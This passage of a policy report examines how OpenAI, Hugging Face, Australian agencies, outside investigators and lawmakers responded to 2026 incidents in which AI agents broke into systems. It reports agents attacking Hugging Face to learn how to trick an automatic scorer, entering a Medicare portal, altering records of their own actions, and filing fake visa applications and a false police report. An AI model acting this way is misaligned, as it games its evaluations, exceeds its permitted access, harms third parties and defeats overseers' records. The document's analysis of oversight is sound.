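| 20 July | OpenAI traced the attack to its agents and told Hugging Face | No clear duty | Its internal records, which Hugging Face could partly check |
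| 21 July | OpenAI told the public | No clear duty | Its own account |
| July and August | OpenAI paused some training | Its own decision | Its own judgement of when to restart |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published reports | A voluntary agreement | Transcripts, access to staff and permission to investigate |
| September | Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry | Congress's power to investigate | Documents and testimony |
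| 30 September | An official confirmed an inquiry by the FTC | Consumer protection law | Documents and testimony |

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for its latest models intended for release. According to OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra*, that pause lasted two weeks, and the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. No government seems to have ordered either measure. The US government had acted against Claude Fable 5 within days, but after an actual break-in it apparently let OpenAI decide how long to stop.

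Hugging Face could expel the agents from its own systems, but it had no power over the computers they ran on. The agents kept attacking OpenAI's internal network until 19 July, six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face ended. If they had moved on to a hospital that week, the hospital would have had to detect and stop them itself.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a stricter rule for the future, under which responders to a severe alarm should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This would clearly improve on the decision of 27 June, but everyone applying the rule works for OpenAI.

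### What the outside investigators could check

Fortune (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say they spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had planned on two, but the company let them return twice. They took no payment from OpenAI. The company gave them about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

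The outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI (2026) had said in July that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test, but the investigators found that the most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Many agents could already produce the answers by cheating, but wrongly thought the scorer might reject them. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed the agents' main reason for the attack.

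OpenAI set limits on the investigation, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary. Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and June and the agents' later activity in OpenAI's network. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal inquiry or planned repairs, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI could also redact the investigators' report, but they say that, apart from the omissions they noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

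The most embarrassing facts, including the decision to let the June test continue, come from OpenAI alone. They are probably true, because a company has little reason to invent evidence of its own mistakes. But nobody outside the company has been able to check whether OpenAI missed other warnings that it did not mention.

The two American inquiries could go further. Baker Botts expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and companies to produce documents, which METR and Redwood had no power to do. Lying to federal investigators is also a crime. But the FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive business practices across the industry, rather than the cause of one attack. Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* reports that the agency's inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Neither the FTC nor Hawley seems to have published findings yet.

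### Eighty-four days in Australia

On 18 June, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent obtained some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, did not notice. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

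| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Under what duty or power | What they needed from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the breach during a review of past tests | Its own decision | Its own records |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia's public inbox for security tips | No clear duty | Its own account |
| 11–15 September | Services Australia read the email and confirmed the weakness | Its responsibility for its own systems | The first warning and where to look |
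| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute learned of the breach | They received the news but had not found the breach | The original email |
| Late September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public and set up a taskforce | Executive authority | Technical details of the breach |
| 6 October | A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI | Parliament's power to hold inquiries | Its testimony |

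The Australian government learned of the breach 84 days after it happened. This commonly cited figure uses the American date for the breach and the Australian date for the email notifying the government; using either country's time for both gives 83 days. For about 55 of the 84 days, OpenAI had not recorded the breach. Its security team knew about the breach for the other 29 days before Australia was told. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports OpenAI's explanation that it had been validating and investigating the facts.

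The Australian authorities then added their own delays. Services Australia checked its public inbox once a day, so its staff read the email about 36 hours after it arrived. The agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cybersecurity, on 15 September. It first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, twelve days after the company offered a briefing, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. Having several responsible agencies did not help much while only one of them had the warning.

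OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear before the parliamentary committee, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The company sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. He promised that OpenAI would in future warn victims before it had all the facts.

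The committee could make the company explain itself in public, although it could not switch off a model in California. Parliament also held its own government to account. Emails that revealed the delays in Canberra became public in November because Fatima Payman, a senator outside the governing party, had asked for them. An inquiry run entirely by the government would have had less reason to publish them.

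### Independent evidence and shared records

Hugging Face was in a much stronger position than Services Australia because it had found the attack itself and could check OpenAI's account against its own records. A report it published later in July supported OpenAI's claim that the agents had been trying to pass a test rather than to do damage, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI contributed to the report, so the report was not completely independent, but the evidence from Hugging Face's systems was. Services Australia could confirm the weakness in its portal only after OpenAI had told it where to look.

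Detecting one attack led to the discovery of many others. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing old tests after the Hugging Face incident, and by October it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of its own transcripts. It found no similar breach of an Australian government website, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, but it found that its agents had submitted fake visa applications to the US State Department.

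Most of the overseers, however, relied on OpenAI for their information. METR and Redwood read its transcripts, the Australian committee questioned its executive, and the EU's AI Office asked it for written answers. As with the hypothetical overseers who shared a blind spot, more readers of the same files cannot reveal what is missing from them. To help read the transcripts, METR and Redwood also depended heavily on OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack.

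Even the files may not be fully reliable, because some agents had tried to alter records of their own actions. The investigators saw no successful changes to the original transcripts, but they could check only the period OpenAI had given them.

An outside body would struggle to repeat OpenAI's review, even with complete access. In the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was using about 7,000 specialised chips to search roughly 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. A regulator would probably have to check samples, or compare the developer's records with those of websites the developer's agents had visited. The second method needs less computing and uses evidence that the developer does not control.

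### Which laws required a report?

Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had been trying to devise a standard for its "voluntary actions". "Voluntary" was a fair description of the Medicare case, because Australian law prohibits breaking into computers but does not seem to require an intruder to report itself. The country's data breach law makes organisations report serious breaches of personal information they hold, and OpenAI found no sign that its agent had accessed any. American data breach laws similarly put the duty mainly on the organisation that lost the data. The legislators who wrote them had little reason to expect that an attacker would be a known company willing to report itself.

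California's SB 53 was already in force, but it may not have covered either incident. Under the law, a developer must report losing control of a model only if somebody dies or is injured. It must also report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring, but only if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The Hugging Face agents spent much of their effort trying to fool a scorer, and METR and Redwood found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. OpenAI could therefore argue that it had nothing to report. California keeps these reports out of its public records, so outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI sent one.

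The European rules were stronger as written. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI had signed, calls for a first report within five days of a developer learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI told the European Commission about the Hugging Face incident before it told the public, so it was probably well within that limit. But the AI Act may not cover a model that escapes from a test, and the Commission could not yet fine developers. It is therefore unclear from the record whether OpenAI reported because of the rules or would have done so anyway.

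New York's 72-hour reporting deadline, due to take effect in January, and the one in the proposed FRONTIER Act would both be counted from when the developer learned of an incident. If a similar rule had covered the Medicare breach, Australia might have heard about it by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The rule would not have shortened the 55 days before OpenAI recorded the breach.

These laws would also send reports to American officials, who might not pass them on to a victim abroad. The laws mainly address catastrophic risks, but the Medicare agent took statistics and injured nobody. Requiring developers to warn any organisation whose systems their agent has entered without permission would fill this gap better than a shorter deadline for reporting catastrophes. The victim could then check its systems while the developer was still investigating.

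### Jay Clayton's reporting plan

On 17 October Jay Clayton, who leads the Trump administration's Super Intelligence Force, said setting up a process for reporting AI incidents was one of the Force's main priorities. MeriTalk (2026) reports that he wants companies and federal agencies to identify harm quickly and coordinate their response, and that the Force is considering mandatory reporting. A mandate would go further than the White House Accord, which does not require incident reports. Clayton also said a developer is responsible if its product hacks a website, even if nobody told the product to do so.

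He gave the fake visa applications as an example. Anthropic's agents had submitted one in May and 19 in August, and the company found the problem in late September. The State Department processed none of them. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, a Polish report, adds that an Anthropic agent had also sent Philadelphia police a false report of a killing. Clayton said the government had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations fix their systems and to prevent similar incidents.

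The Force also issued a statement that month calling incident reporting a national security duty, not a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the statement included no enforcement method or penalty. An executive statement cannot create a legal duty by itself, but companies that sell to the government, or fear another order like the one against Fable 5, may still comply. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the Force's role under its charter is to improve the federal response using existing legal powers. Congress would have to act if those powers prove too weak.

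The plan leaves open which incidents count, how quickly companies must report them and who can read the reports. Whether it includes foreign victims also matters, because if the process links only American companies and agencies, Services Australia could still have to wait to be notified by email.

Australia is considering its own mandatory system, which OpenAI says it would welcome, and the government intends to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the worst ones. According to The Decoder, METR would prefer independent researchers to do this work or at least review it. Their involvement would help with the warnings of May and June, which the August investigation mostly excluded. But unless a law gave the researchers access, the developer would still choose what they could study.

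### Would one regulator have done better?

A single regulator might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face if it had kept inspectors inside OpenAI since May, with full access to its records and the power to stop a test. There were warnings weeks beforehand that it could have acted on. It could also have required OpenAI to monitor the agents' reasoning during these tests. OpenAI says its monitoring system, which was not running on them, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. On 27 June, the regulator would have had less reason than OpenAI to let the test continue, because it had no product to finish.

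But OpenAI's employees had the same access and failed to connect what different teams had seen. An inspector who knew about the June alarm but not the May message board might have made the same mistake. The claim about the monitoring system is also weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI already knew what to look for when it tested the system.

The case for giving one regulator sole authority is even weaker. Hugging Face discovered the attack without waiting for permission or information from anyone, and the Australian parliament had its own reasons to press OpenAI for answers. An American regulator might have kept the Medicare breach confidential to protect an American company or an investigation. These incidents are good reasons to add a regulator with direct access, but not to replace the other authorities with it.

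### Would voluntary disclosure have been enough?

OpenAI's disclosures were already close to voluntary, so they are a better test of this alternative. OpenAI notified Hugging Face the same day it linked its agents to the attack, and told the public a day later. It took about four weeks to tell Australia about a breach that its own security team had already recorded. The attack on Hugging Face was much more serious, which may explain some of the difference. But Hugging Face was also better able to expose OpenAI, because it knew it had been attacked and had evidence pointing to the company, while Services Australia did not know about its breach. Two cases cannot show which explanation matters more.

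OpenAI's reporting of hacks improved without a new law. Kwon told the committee that the company had warned the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. By then, Albanese had publicly criticised its earlier delay, and OpenAI was facing a parliamentary hearing. Fear of further embarrassment or regulation may have prompted the faster warning as much as goodwill did.

The more than 100 notifications suggest that a developer can disclose a great deal without a clear legal duty to do so. But nobody outside the company has a complete list of incidents to compare them with, so it is unclear how much remains hidden. When Kwon testified, OpenAI itself was still searching through tests dating back to November 2025.
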